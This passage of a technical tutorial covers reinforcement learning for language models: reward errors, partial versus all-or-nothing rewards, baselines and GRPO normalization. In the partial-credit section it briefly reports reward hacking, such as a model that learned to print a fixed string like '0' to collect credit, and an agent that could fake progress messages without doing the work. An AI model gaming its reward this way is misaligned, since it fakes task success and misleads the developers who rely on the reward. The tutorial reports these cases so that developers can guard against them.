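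The theorem compares training on the correct rewards with training on rewards that differ only in giving the mediocre output the lowest score. For any time T, if the best output starts improbable enough, training on the correct rewards takes at least T longer to bring the policy close to the maximum ground truth reward.

The proof bounds the two training times separately. Let p now be the best output's initial probability. With the correct rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output keeps losing probability until the mediocre one has almost all of it. The gradient is then tiny, and leaving this state takes a time at least proportional to p^(−14/13). With the wrong score, every output except the best has a negative advantage throughout training, so the policy shifts directly toward the best one, in a time at most proportional to 1/p.

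The difference between these times grows without limit as p shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows only as p^(−1/13). The best output would have to become ten trillion times rarer for that ratio to rise tenfold. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output's initial probability must be below about one in a million, and the policy must put more than 90% of its probability on the mediocre output. The experiments are more informative about ordinary cases, because the policy stalled even when the best output started at 5%. The stall was shorter at 10% and 15%, and sampled gradients gave similar results.

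Changing the algorithm can also shorten the stall. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, weight each term of the gradient according to the product of its advantage and the output's surprisal, −log π(y). This reduces the contribution of the rare, bad outputs whose negative advantages help hold the policy in place. They prove that, in a limiting case of the method, the time to escape the stall grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

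### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort wrong scores by their effect on the ground truth reward:

| Wrong score | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A score below the policy's initial mean score | The output isn't the best one | Usually benign |
| Any wrong score for a very improbable output | Training is short enough | Benign |
| A low score for a mediocre output | The output starts out more probable than the best one, and its true reward is above the initial mean | Can be beneficial |
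| A middling score for a bad output | The output starts out more probable than the best one, and its score lies between the initial mean and the best output's score | Can be harmful, by slowing learning |
| A high score for a bad output | The score exceeds the best output's score | Can be harmful, through reward hacking |

When training follows the exact gradient, the mean score never falls, so an output that scores below the initial mean stays below the mean. Its own contribution to the update therefore stays negative, whether its score is slightly or badly wrong.

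The guarantee for improbable outputs weakens as training gets longer. If all feature vectors have length 1, the highest initial probability it covers becomes about 22,000 times smaller with each extra unit of training time. During a long run, the model can still find and exploit a rare output with an inflated score.

All these effects depend on how similar the outputs are, because the outputs share parameters and changing one output's logit can change the others. If the feature vectors of the best and mediocre outputs point in opposing directions, the best output's probability falls further and the policy takes longer to learn it. From some starting points, the policy never learns to produce the best output, even though some setting of the parameters would make that output almost certain.

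If the two outputs are similar, training that raises the mediocre one's logit also raises the best one's. Shang and colleagues tested this with the starting probabilities in the first table and feature vectors of length 1.5 for the best output and 1 for the mediocre one. At the start, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.11 if the two vectors are unrelated, falls at 0.31 if their inner product is −1.06, and rises at 0.54 if it is +1.06. In the last case, the policy went on to give the best output a high probability without getting stuck. When the outputs are similar enough, scoring the mediocre one low becomes a harmful error instead of a beneficial one, because lowering its logit also lowers the best output's.

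### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which forgives an error if the rejected output scores below the policy's mean, since training is unlikely to make that output more probable. A comparison counts as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), V̄)

where V̄ is the mean score of ten outputs that the starting policy writes for the same prompt.

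The researchers trained four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models, and used ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions. Both kinds of accuracy were much worse predictors when the researchers calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

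The next table shows, for three of the policies, the increase in ground truth reward from the reward model that each measure ranked first.

| Policy | Top model by accuracy | Top model by harm-aware accuracy | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |

Harm-aware accuracy ranked the best reward model first for both Llama policies, but only narrowly. Of the 500 training prompts it uses, the top two reward models differed on only two for the larger policy and four for the smaller one, so another sample of prompts could have reversed the ranking.

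Neither measure predicted the worst result. A small InternLM2 reward model produced the largest gain for OLMo-2-1B-SFT but lowered the ground truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945, even though its harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same for both policies (0.854 and 0.850). Because of how harm-aware accuracy is defined, a reward model that scored everything the policy writes above every output in the preference pairs would get 100%, however badly it ranked the pairs.

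### Partial credit for two constraints

Developers face the same problem when they choose a reward for tasks with several checks. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to an output that passes every check and 0 to the rest, while partial credit raises the reward for each check passed. If only full success matters, partial credit gives middling scores to failed outputs, which can slow learning when many outputs pass only some checks.

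Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two constraints from IFBench, a benchmark for following precise instructions, to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For example, the response must start with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 outputs per prompt, and compared two rewards, one giving 0.5 for each constraint satisfied and the other giving 1 only for satisfying both.

When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the policy learned neither, because it sampled too few full successes. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards usually worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

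A simple calculation shows why the balance matters. The policy can satisfy both constraints, only the first, only the second, or neither. The calculation assumes one logit per outcome and independent constraints. In both rows, the policy fully succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

| Initial success on the two constraints | Growth rate of full success, partial credit | Growth rate of full success, all-or-nothing |
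|---|---|---|
| 60% and 2% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| 11% and 11% | +7.2% | +2.0% |

In the first row, 59% of outputs satisfy only the easier constraint, and they earn more than the mean reward of 0.31. Their share grows fast enough to reduce the share that fully succeeds, even though full success earns the most. In the second row, most outputs satisfy neither constraint, and partial credit moves probability away from them. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change the size of these shifts but not their direction.

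Unequal starting rates don't always cause trouble. With some pairs of constraints, Qwen3-1.7B learned both quickly under partial credit despite a large initial gap. In some of these cases, it failed under the all-or-nothing reward. These failures often happened when full success was close to 0% at the start.

### Partial credit for passing some tests

For code, partial credit is usually the fraction of unit tests a program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing reward over 768 training steps. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

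| Policy and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

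In the first setting, partial credit sped up early training, but the advantage faded. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, also lists among its unsuccessful approaches a reward proportional to the tests passed.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test. They made one small update using partial credit, and the probability of a known correct program barely changed. When they added a rewritten correct program to the group, the same kind of update raised that probability noticeably.

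The fraction of tests a program passed was a poor measure of how close it was to being correct. One brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, while a more promising program with a logical error passed fewer. A language model judged which failed programs were near the correct solution and which took an unproductive approach. On 57% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one unproductive program and discouraged at least one that was nearly right. This fits the theory that partial credit helps learning when it goes to a near copy of the correct answer and hinders it when it goes to an unrelated approach.

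A policy can also earn a high average reward while almost never passing one of the checks. In *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to write FizzBuzz programs, which replace multiples of two numbers with words. With the numbers 3 and 11 and test inputs from 1 to 60, only 33 is a multiple of both, so a program that ignores the overlap earns 0.983 out of 1 under partial credit. Partway through training with this reward, the policy passed 98% of tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33. The all-or-nothing reward did no better, since no run reached a 90% chance of passing every test.

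Their alternative learns only from pairs in which one output passes every check the other passes, plus at least one more. This avoids having to weigh two easy checks against one hard one, but the method learns nothing from a group with no such pair. It reached 90% in every FizzBuzz run. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's full success rate to 44.7%, compared with 42.5% for partial credit and 41.5% for all-or-nothing rewards.

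Partial credit did clearly better in one of their tests, where Qwen3-0.6B had to solve mathematics problems while following formatting instructions. With written reasoning switched on, 30.7% of its answers were correct and met every instruction, compared with 22.6% under the all-or-nothing reward. With reasoning off, the figures were 19.3% with partial credit and 20.2% with the all-or-nothing reward.

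Partial credit does the most harm when a worthless output can earn it. *Agnostics* (2025) describes giving Qwen3-4B a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it ended up solving fewer problems than it did without the partial reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) guards against a similar exploit. It gives credit for steps such as loading the data, which it detects from printed messages. A separate copy of the model inserts the print statements, because an agent that wrote its own could earn the credit without doing the work.

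### When the policy never fully succeeds

The case for partial credit is strongest when no output ever passes every check, because the all-or-nothing reward then teaches the model nothing. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied puzzles in an invented programming language. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and training with the all-or-nothing reward made no progress.

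Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, with the full success rate still close to zero. When Sun and colleagues switched to the all-or-nothing reward, full success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. The partial-credit warm-up had made full successes just common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce them. On a harder family of puzzles, the policy never produced a full success, even with the warm-up.

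Li and colleagues tried a similar switch after 256 steps and saw no clear gain, probably because their policies could already solve many of the problems.

Other ways of scoring incomplete answers can fail when no attempt fully succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested methods that value each reasoning step by how often attempts continuing from it succeed. If no attempt succeeds, every step has the same value. Using a more capable model to continue the attempts produced varied scores, but the policy still didn't learn the task. Adding suitable easier problems worked, as the section on choosing prompts explains.

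### Choosing between the rewards

Whether to give partial credit depends on what the starting policy can already do, so the first step is to sample from it. About 100 outputs for each of a few hundred prompts are enough to show most of the pattern. Recording each check separately matters because the average score can't distinguish a policy that occasionally passes all the checks from one that always passes the same easy check.

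If the full success rate is p, a group of G outputs contains at least one full success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At p = 1.2%, this probability is 18% for a group of 16 and 69% for a group of 96.

| What the samples show | Reward to try first |
|---|---|
| Many groups contain a full success | All-or-nothing |
| Full success is rare, and one check is much easier than another | All-or-nothing, with larger groups |
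| Full success is rare, and the checks are about equally hard | Partial credit |
| No full success, but some outputs pass more checks than others | Partial credit until full successes appear, then all-or-nothing |
| No full success, and the outputs all pass the same checks | Neither, until easier prompts or a supervised warm-up produce some variation |

Before using partial credit, a developer should also read some of the outputs that would earn it. If most are near copies of a correct answer, the credit is likely to help. If they take a different approach or earn the credit without attempting the task, it is safer to remove it. During training, the warning sign is a rising pass rate on the easy check while full success falls. The developer should then switch to the all-or-nothing reward while the policy still produces some full successes.

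## Choosing a baseline to reduce gradient noise

Policy updates are estimated from a limited number of samples, so they are noisy even when the reward is well designed. Subtracting a baseline from each reward can remove much of this noise without generating more samples.

### What a baseline can and can't change

Let S be ∇log π(y), R the reward and b the baseline. Subtracting a constant b from R leaves the expected gradient E[RS] unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and S therefore averages to zero.

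A random baseline also works if it is independent of y, since E[bS] is then the average of b times the average of S. So the baseline can use the prompt, the rewards of other outputs, or rewards from earlier in training. The same proof applies to each token separately, so a token's baseline can also depend on the text before it. It can even use information hidden from the policy, such as a reference answer, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique*. It can't use later tokens or the output's own reward, because both depend on the token being scored.

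A baseline therefore cannot enlarge an exact gradient that is small because reward variance is low. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, the exact gradient has a length of about 0.003. Without a baseline, the standard deviation of the sampled gradient is 0.40, about 130 times that length. Subtracting the mean reward reduces the standard deviation to 0.002, so the samples show the gradient's direction clearly, but the average step is still only about 0.003 long.

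### The baseline with the least noise

The gradient noise with baseline b is

E[(R − b)² ‖S‖²] − ‖E[RS]‖²

The last term doesn't depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives the optimal baseline:

b* = E[‖S‖² R] / E[‖S‖²]

The baseline that minimizes gradient noise is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each output's gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that outputs with large gradients contribute most to the noise, so the baseline has to fit their rewards most closely.

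For a policy with one logit per output, ‖S‖² is 1 − 2π(y) plus the sum of the squared probabilities. If A, B and C have their usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ‖S‖² is 0.38 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.98 for C. If only A earns a reward of 1, the optimal baseline is 0.19/0.62, or about 0.31, while the mean reward is 0.5. The optimal baseline reduces the noise to 0.037, compared with 0.060 when the mean reward is the baseline.

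Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the difference between the two baselines:

b* − V = Cov(R, ‖S‖²) / E[‖S‖²]

The optimal baseline equals the mean reward only if reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated. As a policy improves, its good outputs become common and their gradients shrink, so the optimal baseline usually falls below the mean.

### A lopsided example

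The gap can be very large. Suppose a policy has a single logit θ and succeeds with probability σ(θ) = 0.9, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then S is 0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a failure, and the true gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Baseline | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mean reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
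| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

Subtracting the mean reward makes the gradient estimate 64 times noisier than using no baseline, because successes then produce almost no update and the rare failures produce a very large one. With the optimal baseline, either outcome gives the exact gradient.

This result depends on the policy having only two outputs, which push the same parameter in opposite directions. Suppose instead that a policy has 1,000 equally likely outputs with one logit each, and 900 of them succeed. The success rate is still 0.9, but every output has the same ‖S‖², so the mean is the optimal baseline. The noise is 0.09 with the mean and 0.90 without a baseline. A language model that solves a problem 90% of the time usually does so with many different texts, so it is closer to this case.

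The lopsided example also depends on failures earning exactly 0. If the two rewards were 101 and 100, the variance would be about 900 without a baseline but still 0.0576 with the mean as the baseline. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so training on its raw scores without a baseline is risky.

### Why the least noise isn't always best

A baseline also affects which output the policy converges to. If the baseline is lower than every reward, each update makes the sampled output more probable, even if it is a bad one, and the policy then samples it more often. Chung and colleagues showed this with natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled output. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs converged to the worse output, depending on the step size.

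They also constructed a case with three outputs in which the minimum-noise baseline can lead the policy to a suboptimal output, while a noisier baseline always leads it to the best one. The minimum-noise baseline can lie below the second-best reward, so sampling the second-best output makes that output more likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with the mean reward as baseline reaches the best output even though the noise in its updates has no upper limit. The paper concludes that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

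These failures may be much less common in language model training, which rarely uses natural policy gradient. But Chung and colleagues saw a similar tendency to commit early when they used the ordinary policy gradient.

### Group means and leave-one-out means

The main baselines in use differ in what they cost and in how they affect the expected gradient:

| Baseline | How to compute it | Effect on the expected gradient | Extra cost |
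|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean | Average the rewards of the prompt's other outputs | None | Several outputs per prompt |
| Group mean | Average all the group's rewards | Multiplies it by (G − 1)/G | Several outputs per prompt |
| Learned critic | Train a network to predict the reward from the text so far | None, if the advantage uses the full observed reward | A second network |
| Running estimate | Average the prompt's past rewards, giving old ones less weight | None, if the update comes after use | A stored record for each prompt |
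| Token-level optimal baseline | Weight the group's rewards by gradient size up to each token | Some distortion in small groups | Several outputs per prompt |

The group mean includes the output's own reward, so it isn't independent of the output. Subtracting the group mean from r_i gives (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the leave-one-out mean, so the expected gradient is half its proper length with two outputs per group and 12.5% too short with eight. A higher learning rate corrects this if every group has the same size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore concludes that only GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective.

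With pass-or-fail rewards, the leave-one-out mean has a variance of p(1 − p)/(G − 1), where p is the success rate and G is the number of outputs per prompt. If ‖S‖² is similar for all outputs, the gradient noise is about G/(G − 1) times what it would be with the exact mean. It is therefore twice as large with two outputs per prompt, but only 14% larger with eight and 7% larger with sixteen. Larger groups also reduce noise by averaging more outputs, but, as Venkatraman and colleagues observe, they do so with any baseline.

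*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group gradient is a U-statistic, here an average over pairs of outputs. Each pair contributes half of (r_i − r_j)(S_i − S_j), so rewards affect the gradient only through their margins within the group. The paper also proves that this gradient is asymptotically as good as one that uses the policy's exact mean reward as its baseline.

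With a fixed sampling budget, however, larger groups mean fewer prompts. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an optimal group size that balances the noise from sampling few prompts against the noise from small groups. According to Zhou and colleagues, this size depends on the data and the model but not on the training budget.

### Borrowing from other prompts

When each prompt has only a few outputs, the baseline can also use rewards from the rest of the batch. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mixes the leave-one-out mean with the average reward of the other prompts. In a large batch, the best weight on that average is v/(v + s), where v is the average variance of the leave-one-out means and s is the variance of the true mean rewards between prompts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this weight is 0.40 with four outputs per prompt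 and 0.22 with eight. The gradient stays unbiased because each output's baseline never uses that output's own reward.

Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems with four outputs per prompt. Accuracy with the mixed baseline was 2.3% to 5.5% higher, in relative terms, than with the leave-one-out mean. They also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with five random seeds. Accuracy with the mixed baseline was 55.2% for two outputs per prompt, 57.3% for four and 58.9% for eight, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best of five other baselines.

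Measured gradient noise fell by 11% to 67% in four training runs. The 67% reduction is hard to attribute to the baseline alone. If ‖S‖² is similar for all outputs, even a perfect baseline can remove only 1/G of the noise, where G is the number of outputs per prompt. With two outputs, that is half. The measurements came from separate training runs, so part of the difference is probably there because the policies had diverged.

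### Learned critics

A critic can update its prediction as an output is generated, so the baseline may fall after a mistaken step, while a group mean gives every token the same baseline. A poorly trained critic leaves the gradient unbiased but can make it noisier. Very large rewards can destabilize the critic's training.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared critics with the group mean as baselines, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. An ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku. A critic that was also given privileged information beat both in all three settings. This information was the solution for the puzzles and Sudoku, and the other outputs in the group with their rewards for the programs.

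The privileged critic explained more of the variation in rewards than the ordinary critic in every setting, which indicates that it reduces the variance of the advantages more. The gap was largest on Sudoku, where the privileged critic also improved the final reward most.

For tasks without useful privileged information, the TETHER method mixes the group's leave-one-out mean with an ordinary critic's prediction. It starts with the group mean alone and shifts towards the critic if the critic would have predicted earlier batches better. TETHER beat the group mean on the puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on programs and still did worse on Sudoku. The comparisons used the same number of sampled outputs but not the same total compute, and running a critic requires extra hardware.

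Some bias can be worthwhile. These experiments all computed advantages from the full observed reward, but in a separate test, relying slightly on the critic's later predictions raised the reward noticeably. That test lowered λ, the setting that controls this reliance, from 1 to 0.999888. Over 8,192 tokens, this small change reduces the final reward's influence on the first token to about 40% of what it was at λ = 1.

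### One output per prompt

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), replace the group with a running estimate of each prompt's success rate. SPO stores discounted counts of successes, α, and failures, β, and uses α/(α + β) as the baseline. If α is 3 and β is 1, the baseline is 0.75 and a failure gets an advantage of −0.75. SPO updates the counts only after computing this advantage. With a discount of 0.9, α becomes 2.7 and β becomes 1.9, which lowers the next baseline to 0.59. SPO discounts the old counts more heavily the more the policy has changed since the prompt was last used.

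Qwen3-8B, solving mathematics problems with Python, reached 63.8% accuracy by majority vote over 32 answers when trained with SPO, compared with 60.4% when trained with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO also chooses prompts by difficulty and normalizes advantages across the batch, so the baseline may not explain the whole gain.

SPO's baseline cut the variance of the advantages by nearly half relative to raw rewards. Xu and Ding report that GRPO's advantages varied even more than raw rewards, but they left out zero-variance groups, which contained 60% to over 80% of GRPO's samples. The remaining groups come mostly from prompts with mixed results, where the variance is high under any baseline, so the comparison is biased against GRPO's group-mean baseline.

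SPO doesn't have to wait for the slowest output in a group. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven completion times, this made collecting a batch 4.35 times faster. Computing the starting estimates requires eight outputs for every prompt before training, but later runs with the same model and data can reuse those estimates.

### Optimal baselines for each token

The optimal baseline depends on ‖S‖² for every output, and calculating that exactly takes an additional backward pass. Li and colleagues approximate it from the probabilities the model has already computed. For each token, they use 1 − 2π(token) plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, the same formula as in the three-output example. A token adds almost nothing if the model was nearly certain to choose it, and about 1 if it was unlikely.

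Their Optimal Token Baseline (OTB) sums these values up to the current token and uses the totals to weight the group's rewards. If a correct output has a total of 2 and a wrong one has a total of 6, the baseline at that token is 2/8 = 0.25 instead of the unweighted average of 0.5. The exact formula requires too much computation, so OTB is optimal only under assumptions about how gradients at different tokens align.

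The weighted average also includes each output's own reward. This multiplies the output's advantage by 1 minus its share of the total weight, so in the example the correct output keeps 75% of its advantage and the wrong one only 25%. Unlike the group mean, which scales every advantage by the same factor, the weighted average favours outputs the model was confident about, though this distortion shrinks as the group grows.

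The next table shows the best scores from training with groups of 16. The models were Qwen3-8B-Base, which reasoned in text alone, and Qwen2.5-7B, which could run Python.

| Baseline | AIME 2024, text only | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2024, with Python | AIME 2025, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 31.4% | 25.3% | 27.6% | 18.5% |
| Leave-one-out mean | 29.0% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 20.1% |
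| Optimal baseline for whole outputs | 33.1% | 30.1% | 30.6% | 21.2% |
| OTB | 37.3% | 30.3% | 41.5% | 28.1% |

The other three methods eventually collapsed, with a sudden jump in the size of the gradient, while OTB stayed stable, so much of its lead may come from training for longer. OTB performed about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups cut the number of generated tokens by 66% to 68%. Estimated gradient noise was lower with OTB, but the estimate used the same approximation of ‖S‖² that OTB uses to choose its baseline, so it isn't independent evidence that OTB reduces noise.

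### The bias from discarding zero-variance groups

The group mean is an unbiased estimate of a prompt's success rate, but only if training keeps every group. Many training systems discard zero-variance groups, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) shows that this biases the advantages in the remaining groups.

Suppose the policy solves a hard prompt 10% of the time and each group has eight outputs. All eight fail in 43% of groups. Removing those groups raises the average group mean from 0.10 to 0.176, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low on average. For easy prompts, most of the discarded groups contain only correct outputs, so the baseline is too low.

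| Success rate | Output | True advantage | Average advantage in the remaining groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | +0.90 | +0.79 |
| 10% | Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 90% | Correct | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| 90% | Wrong | −0.90 | −0.79 |

Correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The average error is zero at a success rate of 50%. Near that rate, it shrinks quickly as the group size G grows. At success rates below 1/G, the estimated advantage is always too low, because any group with mixed results has a mean reward of at least 1/G.

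These errors don't point the expected gradient in a wrong direction, at least before any division by the standard deviation. A zero-variance group contributes nothing to the update even if the system keeps it, so discarding such groups lengthens a prompt's average gradient per remaining group without changing its direction. Nearly all of the shortfall from 0.90 to 0.79 comes from the usual factor of (G − 1)/G, which applies even without discarding.

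Yang and colleagues' correction, HA-DW, compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. On harder prompts, it increases the advantages of correct answers and reduces the penalties for wrong ones. On easier prompts, it does the reverse. If the group's success rate is 0.2 and the overall rate is 0.5, it multiplies the advantages of correct answers by e^0.3 = 1.35 and those of wrong answers by 0.74, before applying a constant scaling factor.

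Adding HA-DW to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, raised average scores by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two coding benchmarks. The models trained were Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest MATH500 problems and changed little on easier ones.

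HA-DW's gains may come more from a change in emphasis than from removing bias. With pass-or-fail rewards, its two multipliers are equivalent to changing the baseline and the weight of the whole prompt. In the example above, the baseline falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and the prompt's weight rises by 23%. A simpler version with a fixed reference rate of 0.5 achieved more than half of the improvement over GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, scoring 47.8% on mathematics compared with 48.7% for the full method and 46.5% for GRPO alone.

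## Setting the reward scale and dividing by the standard deviation

A baseline shifts the zero point of the rewards but doesn't change the differences between them. Developers can change those differences by multiplying every reward by the same constant, or by dividing each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, as GRPO does. Multiplying by a constant mostly affects the size of the update steps and the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation affects how much the policy learns from each prompt and, with some rewards, also changes what it learns.

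### One constant for every reward

Multiplying all rewards by c turns the training objective into

E[c·r] − λ · KL = c · (E[r] − (λ/c) · KL)

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so the best policy is the one that the original rewards would give with a KL coefficient of λ/c. The usual three outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the best policy gives A, the output with a reward of 1, a probability of 0.88. Doubling the rewards raises this to 0.98, and so does halving λ. Halving the rewards lowers it to 0.73. A KL coefficient copied from another project will therefore have a different effect if the spread of the rewards is different.

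Without a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by a constant acts like a change in the learning rate under plain gradient ascent. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The constant scales both, so it cancels. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient estimates by direction alone because two popular optimizers, AdamW and Muon, make updates largely insensitive to the gradient's magnitude.

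Adam can't cancel the reward scale when there is a KL penalty, because it rescales the sum of the reward and penalty gradients without changing their ratio. It also adapts slowly if the scale changes during training. Suppose the gradient is steady and the rewards suddenly become ten times larger. With common Adam settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999), the updates grow to about five times their normal size within 20 steps and are still 25% too large after 1,000. A developer who switches reward models partway through a run can expect such a jump.

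### What division does to one group

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves out both the division by the standard deviation and GRPO's adjustment for output length. The next table compares the advantages with and without the division for groups of eight outputs with pass-or-fail rewards. In cells with two advantages, the first is for a correct output and the second is for a wrong one.

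| Successes out of 8 | Advantages without division | Advantages with division | Multiplier without division | Multiplier with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

The multipliers come from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For pass-or-fail rewards, the whole group's update is

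multiplier × (average ∇log π of correct outputs − average ∇log π of wrong outputs)

A group with k successes among G outputs has standard deviation σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The multiplier is σ if the advantages are divided by σ, and σ² if they are not. With division, each correct output has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ). The update averages over all G outputs, so the k correct outputs have a combined weight of k(G − k)/(G²σ), which equals σ. The wrong outputs have the same combined weight with the opposite sign.

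A lone success gets a larger advantage than a success in an evenly split group, but the group with the lone success still has a smaller multiplier. For a group with one success in eight, the multiplier is 44% of an evenly split group's without division by the standard deviation and 66% with it.

For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a prompt counts but not the average direction of its update. If p is the success rate, ∇log π averages ∇p/p over correct outputs and −∇p/(1 − p) over wrong ones, however many successes the group contains. The update from any group with both correct and wrong outputs therefore points, on average, in the direction that raises p. Yang and colleagues show that division also rescales the bias in the advantages that comes from discarding zero-variance groups, but doesn't remove it.

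### The objective behind the division

In a very large group, the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore ascends the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives. Dr. GRPO ascends the average success rate p. This result leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

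Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight partial progress differently. Raising a prompt's success rate from 48% to 53% adds 0.10 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 1% to 6%, or from 94% to 99%, adds 0.29. Dr. GRPO's objective increases by the same amount in all three cases.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues turn this into a recipe for training on a chosen objective. The objective can be any function F of the success rate, and the recipe multiplies each undivided advantage by the slope of F at the group's success rate. The table shows several choices of F and the weight each gives to a small improvement at three success rates, assuming large groups.

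| Multiplier for r − p | Objective | Weight at 5% success | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dr. GRPO) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/√(p(1 − p)) (GRPO) | 2·arcsin(√p) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| √((1 − p)/p) | arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)) | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1/p | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 4(1 − p)³ | Chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

### Extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts

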